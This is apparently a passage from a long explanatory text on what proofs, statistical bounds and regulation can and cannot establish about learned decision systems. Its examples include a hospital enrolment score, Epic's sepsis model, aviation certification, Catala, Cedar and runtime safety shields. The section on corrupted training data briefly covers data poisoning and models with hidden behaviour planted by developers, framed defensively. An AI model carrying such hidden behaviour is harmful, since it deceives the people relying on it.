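With 10,000 cases and ε = 0.0136, the right-hand side is 0.05, so at 95 percent confidence the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured one. The result doesn't depend on how the model works, so it applies to both the hospital's two weights and a large neural network. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

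The hospital has to fix the model first. If it tries 100 scores on the same 10,000 cases and keeps the best, that score may have done well on those cases by chance. Multiplying the right-hand side by 100 allows for this and widens the margin to 2.0 points.

Training is a much larger search of the same kind, so error on the training data is a weaker guide to error on new data. Bagnall and Stewart's *Certifying the True Error* presents MLCert, a system that uses Coq to prove bounds based on either training data or separate test data. One example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its weights took up 127,104 bits, so training could in principle have chosen any of 2<sup>127,104</sup> models. The network was right on 95.8 percent of the 240,000 training images, but the bound based on those images guaranteed only 53 percent on new ones. A cruder network with 2-bit weights got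 92.5 percent right and had a guarantee of 77 percent, because there were fewer models to choose from. With 40,000 separate test images, the guarantee for the first network rose to 94 percent.

MLCert's bound on training error requires a finite set of possible models. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, proved a result in Lean that allows infinitely many. It measures how well a class of functions can fit pure noise. One labels each training case + or − by tossing a coin, finds the function in the class that best matches those labels, and averages the quality of the match over all possible tosses. The result, R, is the Rademacher complexity. If the functions take values between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's average on the sample is within

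2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

of its true average. With b = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 cases, the second term is 0.024. For simple linear scores with limited weights, R shrinks as the sample grows. Large neural networks can often fit random labels, in which case R is large and the bound may guarantee nothing.

According to *Bound to Disagree* (2026), error bounds for deep networks are typically too loose to be informative, impossible to compute, or limited to special kinds of model. The paper proposes proving a tight bound for a substitute model and then limiting how often the original model disagrees with it. If the substitute is wrong on at most 10 percent of cases and the two models disagree on at most 3 percent, the original is wrong on at most 13 percent.

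Such theory is also becoming easier to check by machine. In *AI4SLT*, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) produced about 30,000 lines of Lean, including sharp error bounds for least squares, in roughly 500 hours of supervised work. People planned the proofs and an AI agent wrote them. The work exposed assumptions that standard textbooks leave unstated. But few people doubted Hoeffding's inequality even before it was checked in a proof assistant. The hospital has more reason to doubt that its test cases are independent draws from the patients it will treat.

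All these bounds concern the label. The step from label to need uses the same arithmetic as the substitute model:

P(decision ≠ need) ≤ P(decision ≠ label) + P(label ≠ need)

Suppose the label is "high cost next year" and the program's decisions disagree with it for 10 percent of 10,000 test patients. By Hoeffding's inequality, the first term is then at most 11.4 percent. If doctors find that high cost and real need disagree for 20 percent of patients, the program could be wrong about need for up to 31.4 percent. More billing data would not reduce the 20 percent disagreement between cost and need.

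### The Epic sepsis model

Early treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can save lives. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, and independent researchers then tested it on their own patients. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

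Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, mention some likely reasons. The developers had compared the model with labels that did not come from a clinical definition of sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input, although doctors often give them because they already suspect an infection. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

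Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It did better at every site, but catching 60 percent of sepsis cases required an alarm threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. At thresholds set this way, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

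The 60 percent figure excludes patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score, which it cannot do in the first hour unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30.1 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught at most about 42 percent of all cases there.

Hoeffding's inequality, applied to a test at Michigan, bounds the error only for Michigan's patient population, so it would not have predicted the differences between sites. Suppose a model is wrong for 4 percent of patients with simple illnesses and 24 percent of those with complicated ones. Its error is 5 percent in a hospital where 5 percent of patients have complicated illnesses, and 12 percent in one where 40 percent do. A proof can cover such a change if its size is limited. If no set of patients changes its share of the population by more than d, the error changes by at most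 d. Here d is 35 percentage points, so the proof would guarantee only that the error at the second hospital is at most 40 percent, and someone would have to know d in advance.

Overall accuracy can also hide missed cases when a condition is rare. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 2.2 percent of visits involved sepsis, so a model that never raised an alarm would be right 97.8 percent of the time. A random sample of 10,000 visits would include only about 220 sepsis cases, so the margin for the share of those cases caught would be about 9 points, compared with 1.4 points for overall accuracy.

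The sepsis label is uncertain too. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version against three established definitions, using the same 198,494 hospital visits in the Mass General Brigham system. The definitions yielded 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases, and the model's AUC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively.

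Both teams used the Sepsis-3 definition for their main comparisons, and it counts a patient only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If doctors miss a case and never treat it, the label is "no sepsis", and a model that also misses it is scored as correct. An alarm can also change the label by prompting a doctor to order antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues prevented this by hiding the scores from clinicians. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring. Neither study was designed to test whether the alarms save lives.

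### Proofs of fairness

A model can have low overall error and still treat one group badly. FairSquare, a tool that Aws Albarghouthi and colleagues published in 2017, proves fairness properties of decision programs. Its user supplies the program, a definition of fairness and a population model, which is a mathematical description of how common each kind of person is. One definition, based on a US hiring guideline, requires a minority's acceptance rate to be at least 80 percent of the majority's.

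FairSquare calculates the rates by dividing the possible inputs into boxes. It finds boxes in which the program always accepts, and their total probability under the population model is a lower limit on the acceptance rate. Boxes in which the program always refuses give an upper limit. As the tool adds boxes, the limits move closer together. Once the minority's lower limit reaches 9 percent and the majority's upper limit falls to 11 percent, the ratio must be at least 0.818, and the proof is complete. A later tool, VeriFair, estimates the rates by random sampling, which suits larger networks but leaves a very small chance of a wrong answer.

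The result holds only for the population in the model, and the user also has to choose among conflicting definitions of fairness. A 2018 paper by Joshua Loftus and colleagues, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, compares the main ones. Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Equalised odds requires that people with the same true need have the same chance of acceptance, whatever their group. Calibration requires that the same share of accepted people in each group have the need.

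Suppose 50 of 100 patients in group A need extra care, and 20 of 100 in group B. The program enrols 40 of the 50 and 16 of the 20, which is 80 percent in each group. It also enrols 10 patients in A and 4 in B who don't need care, so 80 percent of the enrolled patients in each group need it, as calibration requires. But the program has then enrolled 20 percent of the patients in A who don't need care (10 of 50) and 5 percent of those in B (4 of 80), which violates equalised odds. To raise B's rate to 20 percent, it would have to enrol 16 patients in B who don't need care. Then only half of B's enrolled patients would need care, and calibration would fail. Demographic parity fails in both cases because the program enrols a larger share of A than of B.

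The conflict disappears if the program makes no mistakes or if both groups have the same level of need, but real cases seldom meet either condition. A dispute over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, centred on this conflict. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score violated equalised odds, and the score's maker replied that it was calibrated. Both claims could be true, and a verifier could have proved either one.

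A fairness proof also doesn't establish that the label is the right one. The score that Obermeyer's team studied was roughly calibrated for cost, so a proof of calibration with a reasonable tolerance could have succeeded. A proof that changing a patient's race never changes the score would have been trivial, because the program didn't use race as an input. Neither proof would have revealed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

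### Corrupted training data

Someone who can add false records to the training data may be able to change the model. Bagnall and Stewart warn that their bounds give no protection against this, because such data misrepresent the population. But other methods can limit how many decisions a given number of false records could change.

One method, deep partition aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2021), trains many models and decides by majority vote. Suppose the hospital divides its past records into 25 groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on each record's contents, and trains a separate score on each group. Adding or removing one record then affects only one group, and so changes at most one vote. If 19 scores vote to refuse a patient and 6 vote to enrol, an attacker has to change at least 7 votes to reverse the decision. The hospital can therefore prove that adding or removing up to 6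 records could not have changed the decision, whatever those records contained. But each score is trained on only a twenty-fifth of the data, so it may be less accurate.

The guarantee covers a limited number of records, so it works best against an outsider who can insert only a few. A billing office that enters thousands of records wrongly would exceed any realistic limit. The method also doesn't help with a poorly chosen label, as in Obermeyer's data, where every recorded cost could have been correct. A dishonest developer could hide behaviour in a model without corrupting the data, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient test can detect some behaviour of this kind.

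### Whether hand-written rules deserve more trust

Supporters of learned criteria can reply that nobody proves hand-written ones right either. If a committee of doctors decides to enrol everyone with three or more chronic conditions, no theorem shows that three is the right number. Requiring proof that a learned score is right before using it would hold it to a standard that the committee's rule doesn't meet.

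Obermeyer's study offers some support for this reply. Doctors could consider things the score missed, but 19.2 percent of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3 percent expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores. That difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent, so a model with a better label would have corrected far more of the bias than the doctors did. This comparison is an imperfect test of human judgement, because the doctors saw the program's scores and administrative rules also affected who enrolled.

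One advantage of a written rule is that people can argue with its reasons. If a hospital announced that it would give extra care to its most expensive patients, somebody would probably object that some sick people cost little. Designers of a learned score also treat cost as a measure of sickness when they choose it as the label, but patients and most doctors may never hear about that choice. Publishing the label in plain words would remove much of this difference, even if the model is too complicated to read.

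A fair test compares the learned score with whatever the hospital would otherwise use. The hospital could stop changing the score, then ask doctors who haven't seen it to examine a random sample of patients and judge how much each needs extra care. The sample has to include patients the program would refuse, because its worst mistakes are among them. The hospital would then compare the score's decisions, the committee's rule and its existing referrals with the doctors' judgements. With 1,000 patients, the margin of error for each error rate is about 4.3 percentage points. If only 120 of them belong to a minority, the margin for that group is about 12 points, so the hospital should examine more patients from that group.

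Doctors' judgements are also a proxy, though a closer one than cost. They don't show whether the neediest patients gain the most from the programme, as health systems generally assume. If the hospital has fewer places than suitable patients, it could fill some places by lottery across a wide range of scores, then compare the later health of patients who did and didn't get one. The score would be a good basis for enrolment if patients with high scores gained clearly more from the care than those with low scores. The hospital would need to repeat these checks when its patients or treatments change.

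## How far verification reaches in high-stakes systems

Proof is ordinary engineering practice in some fields, but in others, including the hospital's, regulators ask for trials and statistics instead. Much of the difference depends on whether people can write down exactly what the system should do and whether a machine can measure the facts it needs.

### Proof in place of tests in aircraft

Aircraft makers have to show regulators that their software meets its requirements, usually by following the standard DO-178. Moy and Ledinot (2013) reported in *Testing or Formal Verification* that nobody had attributed a death to software that implemented its requirements wrongly since 1992, when version DO-178B appeared. (The later 737 MAX crashes came from a faulty design, not from a failure to implement the requirements.) A project can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest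 of development.

The current version, DO-178C, dates from late 2011. Its supplement DO-333 lets developers replace some tests with proofs. According to NASA's *DO 330 case studies RC*, applicants can use the supplement to earn credit for formal methods without first justifying them as an alternative to the usual methods.

Airbus has used formal verification on parts of the software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. During design, an engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each C function. Once the function is written, a tool tries to prove that it meets them. These "unit proofs" replace unit tests, which run one function at a time on chosen inputs. Airbus still tests the assembled program, because its engineers write the requirements for the whole program in ordinary language and a proof about source code doesn't cover timing or hardware faults.

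Tests have a weakness that the standard tries to correct. If no test ever runs some part of the code, that part could do something nobody asked for. Testers therefore measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. A proof doesn't run the code at all, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other tasks:

- Prove every requirement, and justify every assumption in the proofs, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
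- Check that the requirements give an output for every possible input.
- Show that each output depends only on the inputs that the design names.
- Look for code that serves no requirement.

The second task would catch the gap in a hospital specification with the rule "enrol above 6.5, refuse below 6.5", which doesn't cover a patient who scores exactly 6.5. But it can't find a requirement that nobody thought of. Moy and Ledinot say that no formal method can do that in general, and that errors in software already in service tend to come from the requirements rather than the code. For the fourth task, the standard requires a review or some other non-formal analysis, since a practical proof tool would miss some of the surplus code.

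The French company Dassault-Aviation experimentally used proof on the flight-control software for its Falcon business jets, working with software units of about 50,000 lines. Its engineers wanted to know whether abnormal inputs could violate any of a few hundred internal conditions, most of them simple limits on a number. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of these conditions, and deductive tools proved the rest. An expert needed about a month to set up the analysis. Checking the conditions by hand took about as long, but engineers had to repeat it for every release, so rerunning the automated analysis saved about a person-month on each release after the first.

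In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same flight guidance system. They matched the results to the objectives in DO-178C, which illustrates what a regulator would receive.

### Learned components in aircraft

Other industries' standards also assume that somebody can compare readable code with a specification. The research site LogicalHacking cites EN 50128 (railways) and Common Criteria (computer security) as examples, and notes that a neural network has no such code.

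Older certification methods fit neural networks badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent structural coverage. Engineers also can't trace a weight back to the requirement it serves. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* concludes that existing software guidance is inadequate for learned components. The agency separates systems whose weights stay fixed in service from those that keep learning, and treats the latter as a subject for research.

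Aviation grades each component by the worst effect its failure could have, from level A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). The European regulator, EASA, announced that it would at first accept learned components only at level C or lower. The FAA has started with individual projects at low levels. In one, Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is level D because the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could show compliance.

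Both regulators have helped write a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its drafters planned a first edition for mid-2026 that would cover only levels C and D, because they had not agreed on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA was worried about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a network and would prefer evidence about the finished network. EASA was still exploring possible forms of evidence, including the kind of formal network analysis that researchers have done for ACAS Xu.

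European rules were also unfinished in September 2026. EASA had published its first proposal in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. EASA plans a second proposal that would adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 it also released draft guidance on advanced automation, including operations with no human user present.

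EASA (2026) summarised its approach for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The agency wants evidence about the choice and quality of the data, the system's performance on normal and unusual cases, its robustness, the role of its users, and how the operator will notice if performance declines. The summary does not mention formal proof.

### Tax and benefit law as code

Many tax and benefit statutes describe a calculation in enough detail that programmers can translate them paragraph by paragraph, which gives public administration a source of specifications that aviation lacks.

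France calculates income tax with a program written in M, a language its tax authority designed around 1990. Denis Merigoux, Raphaël Monat and Jonathan Protzenko worked out exactly what M programs mean and in 2021 published a new compiler, Mlang, checked against the authority's private tests. They found that the published M code wasn't enough to reproduce everyone's tax, because unpublished C code ran it several times for some households. M also had conventions that readers of the tax code wouldn't guess, such as treating any number divided by zero as zero.

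Merigoux and Protzenko, with Nicolas Chataing, also designed Catala, a language for writing new legal programs. Each paragraph of the statute appears next to the code that implements it, so a lawyer and a programmer can check them together. Statutes usually state a general rule and add exceptions later, sometimes many pages later, and Catala programs have the same structure. For example, section 121 of the US tax code exempts up to $250,000 of profit from the sale of a home, and a later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples who file together. In an ordinary language, the programmer would have to go back and rewrite the first rule. In Catala, the exception stands on its own, and the program chooses as follows:

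- If no exception applies, it uses the general rule.
- If one exception applies, it uses that exception.
- If two or more apply and the code gives neither priority, it stops and reports a conflict.

The team used the proof assistant F* to prove that the central steps of Catala's compiler preserve a program's meaning. When they translated the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

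Some problems were in the law itself. A rule may say that a right begins one month after an event. If the event happens on 31 January, the right could begin on the last day of February or on 1 March, and programming libraries differ on which date they return. Monat, Aymeric Fromherz and Merigoux built an analyser to find calculations whose result depends on this choice, and in 2024 they reported several in the French housing benefits. A proof could show that a program follows either reading, but someone with legal authority has to choose between them. Until the analyser found these cases, a programmer might have made that choice without noticing.

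Keeping the statute next to the code might also have exposed Robodebt earlier. Its programmers would have had to name the paragraph that allowed the government to treat average income as actual income, but none did. But the method can't establish the facts that a statute refers to. If a benefit depends on whether two people live as a couple, an official still has to find out, and the program receives only "yes" or "no".

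### Access control at Amazon

A cloud service has to decide, for every request, whether the user may take the requested action on a file. Amazon's language Cedar lets customers write the rules as short policies. A hospital might have one policy that lets doctors read the records of patients on their own ward, and another that forbids anyone from reading a sealed record.

Amazon's team wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved that it denies a request unless some policy permits it, that a policy forbidding a request overrides every policy permitting it, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the decision. Another theorem covers the validator, which checks new policies against a description of the customer's data. If the validator accepts a policy, evaluating that policy won't fail with a type error, such as comparing a name with a number. The theorem doesn't cover a few other errors,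 including arithmetic overflow.

Customers' requests go to a faster program written in Rust, which the theorems don't cover. To check that it agrees with the verified program, the team runs both on huge numbers of randomly generated policies and requests and investigates any difference. In 2024 Craig Disselkoen and colleagues reported that the proofs had exposed 4 bugs in the validator, and that random testing had exposed 21 more in various parts of Cedar. The tests also covered parts that nobody had modelled, so the two numbers don't show which method is better at finding bugs.

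Cedar has no general loops, so tools can translate questions about a customer's policies into logic and have a solver answer them. After an administrator tidies up 50 policies, the solver can determine whether the new set allows any request that the old one refused and, if so, produce an example. This is more useful to most customers than a theorem about Cedar itself, since they are likely to make mistakes in their own policies.

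Amazon has also replaced the engine that checks access requests across its cloud, which handles about a billion of them a second. The new engine has a proof written in the language Dafny. Before switching over in 2024, Amazon compared the two engines' answers on about 10<sup>15</sup> real requests.

Access control suits proof because the policy almost completely determines the right answer, leaving only a few facts about the user and the file to be supplied. If the staff list still includes a nurse who left last month, Cedar will apply the policy correctly and still give her access.

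### Checking a chatbot's answers against a policy

Amazon sells a related tool for language models, called Automated Reasoning checks. Suppose a hospital has a chatbot that answers questions about the extra-care programme, and its written policy says that patients aged 65 or over with at least two emergency visits in the past year may apply directly. The tool works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the policy into logical rules, and the hospital's staff review them.
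2. When a patient asks a question, a language model translates the question and the chatbot's answer into the same logical terms.
3. A solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them, or would need further facts to settle.
4. The tool reports the result, or reports that the translation was ambiguous.

For a 70-year-old with two visits, the solver would confirm "you may apply". The third step is as reliable as the solver. The first two are autoformalisation, which is prone to the errors that researchers have measured in mathematics. If the model translated the policy's "and" as "or", the solver would also confirm "you may apply" for a 70-year-old with no visits. The solver can't check whether the patient has counted the visits correctly.

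Amazon advertised up to 99 percent "verification accuracy" when it made the tool generally available in August 2025. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and "up to" makes it a best case. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether errors are more common in the cases that matter most. The system in the LeanSide study translated about 96.5 percent of all steps correctly, but it misrepresented 19 percent of the steps that contained a mistake.

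A hospital could test the tool by writing a few hundred answers it knows to be wrong, in the words patients and chatbots use, and counting how many the tool confirms. It should also count the correct answers for which the tool gives no verdict, because a tool that gives no verdict on most answers can be very accurate about the rest and still be of little use.

The tool's main advantage is that staff can read and correct its rules, which they can't do with the chatbot's weights. It is better suited to questions that a written policy settles, such as who may apply, than to questions about which treatment would help.

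### A verified limit around a learned controller

Where physical safety is at stake, engineers can avoid proving anything about a neural network by surrounding it with a simpler program that they can verify. Lui Sha described this approach, called the Simplex architecture, in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). A complex controller runs the system as long as the system is far enough from danger. When it gets too close, a switch gives control to a simple, verified controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

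Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback is to brake hard. The switch and the brakes need 0.5 seconds to take effect, and the car then slows by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

so the fallback must act by the time the obstacle is 50 m away.

The proof uses an invariant, like Hoare's division program. Let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the braking rate. Once the brakes are working, the claim is that

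d ≥ v<sup>2</sup> / (2b)

remains true until the car stops. The left-hand side shrinks at the rate v, because the car is approaching at that speed. Since v falls at the rate b, the right-hand side shrinks at the rate 2v × b / (2b), which is also v. The gap between the two sides therefore never changes. When v reaches 0, d is still at least 0, so the car stops before it hits the obstacle.

This argument doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so the controller could be a network a thousand times larger than any a verifier can handle. But the proof must allow for what the controller might do before the brakes take effect. If it can accelerate at 2 m/s<sup>2</sup> during the half second, the car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs another 44.1 m to stop, so the switch has to act at about 54.4 m instead of 50 m.

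Shielding is a finer version of the same idea. A shield checks each action the learned controller proposes and replaces only those that would make safety impossible to guarantee. Suppose the shield checks actions every half second and the brakes work at once. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 52 m left, accelerating until the next check would leave it 41.75 m to stop in when it needs 44.1 m, so the shield blocks that action. Holding its speed would leave 42 m when it needs 40 m, so the shield allows it.

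For a system with finitely many states, a tool can calculate which actions to allow. It starts with all the states in which nothing bad has happened. It then removes every state where each available action could lead outside the set, depending on what the surroundings do, and repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. From any remaining state, at least one action is sure to keep the system inside the set, and the shield permits only such actions. In a 2018 paper, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. The shield can be active during training too, so the controller doesn't have to crash to learn.

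Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend safety monitors to reduce the trust placed in learned components. In their view, robustness proofs about single images provide no evidence that a whole vehicle is robust. They also warn against assuming that different parts fail independently. For example, if a camera network fails to detect a pedestrian and the monitor gets its distances from the same network, the monitor will miss the pedestrian too.

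A shield can also be too cautious. A car that never moves satisfies the theorem about braking, so designers need separate evidence that a shielded car can make progress in traffic.

### Checking that the physics still holds

On a wet road the same car might slow by only 3 m/s every second. It then needs

20 × 0.5 + 20<sup>2</sup> / (2 × 3) ≈ 77 m

If the fallback acts at 50 m, the car has 40 m left when the brakes take effect. Its speed at the obstacle is √(20<sup>2</sup> − 2 × 3 × 40), about 12.6 m/s, or 45 km/h. The theorem is still true, but it applies only to dry roads.

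ModelPlex, introduced by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer in 2014, produces runtime monitors that check for such failures. It starts from a model of the car that has already been proved safe and derives a condition on two successive measurements, which holds only if the model could have moved from the first to the second. As long as the measurements satisfy the condition, the car is behaving as the model allows and the safety theorem applies to it. The derivation is a formal proof, so engineers don't have to trust that someone translated the model into a monitor correctly.

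The dry-road model predicts that braking will reduce the speed by 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second. On the wet road the speed falls by only 0.3 m/s, and the monitor reports that the model no longer fits. A second kind of monitor checks each command before the car carries it out, and can replace a command that the model does not permit.

In this example the warning comes too late, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. The check has to happen while there is still room to respond. The car could brake lightly from time to time to measure the grip, or use a rain sensor and switch to the 77 m limit when the road is wet. It could also keep 77 m at all times, which is safer but wastes road space on dry days, and even 77 m isn't enough on ice.

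The limit also needs a margin for measurement error. If the distance sensor can read up to 2 m too high, the car has to act when the reading is about 79 m.

### Decisions without a measurable failure

All of this works for a car because people agree on what a collision is and sensors can measure how close the car is to one. The car can also stop, which is usually a safe fallback.

A lender has neither. If it relies on a learned score to refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it, its data will never reveal the mistake, because that person never gets the chance to repay. Even with perfect predictions, people would disagree about how much risk a lender should accept and whether it may treat applicants differently because of where they live. The lender also has no safe fallback, because refusing harms those who would have repaid and lending can harm those who can't.

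The hospital has the same difficulty. It can't avoid wrongful refusals by enrolling everyone, because it has a limited number of places.

A lender or a hospital can still set verified limits on how a score is used if it can state them in terms of recorded facts. The lender could forbid any loan whose repayments exceed a third of the applicant's recorded income. The hospital could require that the program never refuse a patient with three or more emergency admissions on record, and send such cases to a doctor instead. Proving that the program meets these requirements would be easy. But the seriously ill patient with 1 visit and cost band 3 has no emergency admissions, so the hospital's limit wouldn't apply to that patient.

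### What regulators ask for in medicine and credit

Regulators in these fields mostly ask how well a system performs on people. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for disease and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it in a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites. Their targets, set beforehand, were to detect more than 85 percent of the patients with disease and clear more than 82.5 percent of those without. The program achieved 87.2 and 90.7 percent.

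The FDA also expects makers to document and test their software. The maker of a device that uses a learned model can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can update the model within the plan's limits without a new application for each update. This process does not require a formal proof, although a maker could include one in its evidence about the software.

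The hospital's enrolment program might not count as a medical device, because it distributes a service and doesn't diagnose anyone. But a 2024 federal rule required hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision tools use characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

US law gives a refused credit applicant the right to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements this right, also sets conditions for scoring systems that use an applicant's age. The lender must build such a system from data on people who did and didn't prove creditworthy, validate it with accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. In guidance issued in 2011, US banking regulators asked banks to have independent staff challenge a model's design and compare its predictions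 with actual outcomes.

For a simple score, a proof could support one of these duties by showing that the reasons in the letter are always the factors that lowered the applicant's score the most.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, such as health care. A public hospital in Europe that used the enrolment program would therefore probably have to comply.

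The Act requires a level of accuracy "appropriate" to the system's purpose, and the provider must declare that level and how it measured it. The system must withstand errors and faults as far as possible, for example with backup systems, and resist attempts to corrupt its training data or make it fail with altered inputs. Data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must test the system against measures and thresholds they set in advance.

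The Act does not require a mathematical proof of any of this. A provider's evidence could include a robustness proof or a verified parser, but it could also include well-designed tests.

One of the EU AI Act's less noticed duties requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. A proof can't establish whether those assumptions are right. The maker of the score that Obermeyer's team studied could have declared good accuracy in predicting cost. Under this duty, it would also have had to state that it was treating cost as a measure of need, and a doctor or an auditor could then have objected. The duty's effect will depend on whether anyone outside the company reads the statement, because providers assess their own compliance for most uses on the high-risk list.

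These duties do not apply yet. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them so that technical standards could be ready first. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as employment, education, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products with their own EU legislation, such as medical devices. In general, a system in service before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Act mostly does not apply directly to civil aviation, but EASA's proposed rules are meant to bring equivalent requirements into aviation law.

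### The evidence for each part of the hospital program

A hospital would need several kinds of evidence to justify trusting its program, and its programmers could supply only some of them.

| Part | What can be proved | What other evidence is needed | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | The fields are in range, the signature is valid, and errors up to a stated size can't change the decision | Comparison of a random sample with appointment notes and bills | Auditors, and patients who check their own records |
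| Code that fetches and reads the record | It accepts only well-formed records and never crashes | Tests with the hospital's real database | Software team |
| Weights | The stated procedure, run on the stated data, produced them | Comparison of past patients with present ones | Hospital's statisticians |
| Score as a measure of need | Limits on its error in predicting the target label | Examination of randomly chosen patients, including refused ones | Doctors who haven't seen the scores |
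| Threshold test | The program enrols a patient exactly when s(x) ≥ 6.5 | Reasons for choosing 6.5, given the number of places | Hospital management, answerable to patients and the public |
| Limits on the score | No patient with three or more recorded emergency admissions gets an automatic refusal | Evidence that the limit protects the right patients | Doctors |
| Compiled program and machine | The machine code does what the source code says | Hardware tests and reports of known faults | Suppliers and the hospital's engineers |
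| Use of the rule in each case | The published rule, applied to this record, gives this decision | A reliable publication date, and a check that no patient is missing | Newspaper or public register, and patients' groups |
| Extra care | Nothing about its effect on health | Comparison of the later health of patients who did and didn't receive it | Medical researchers |
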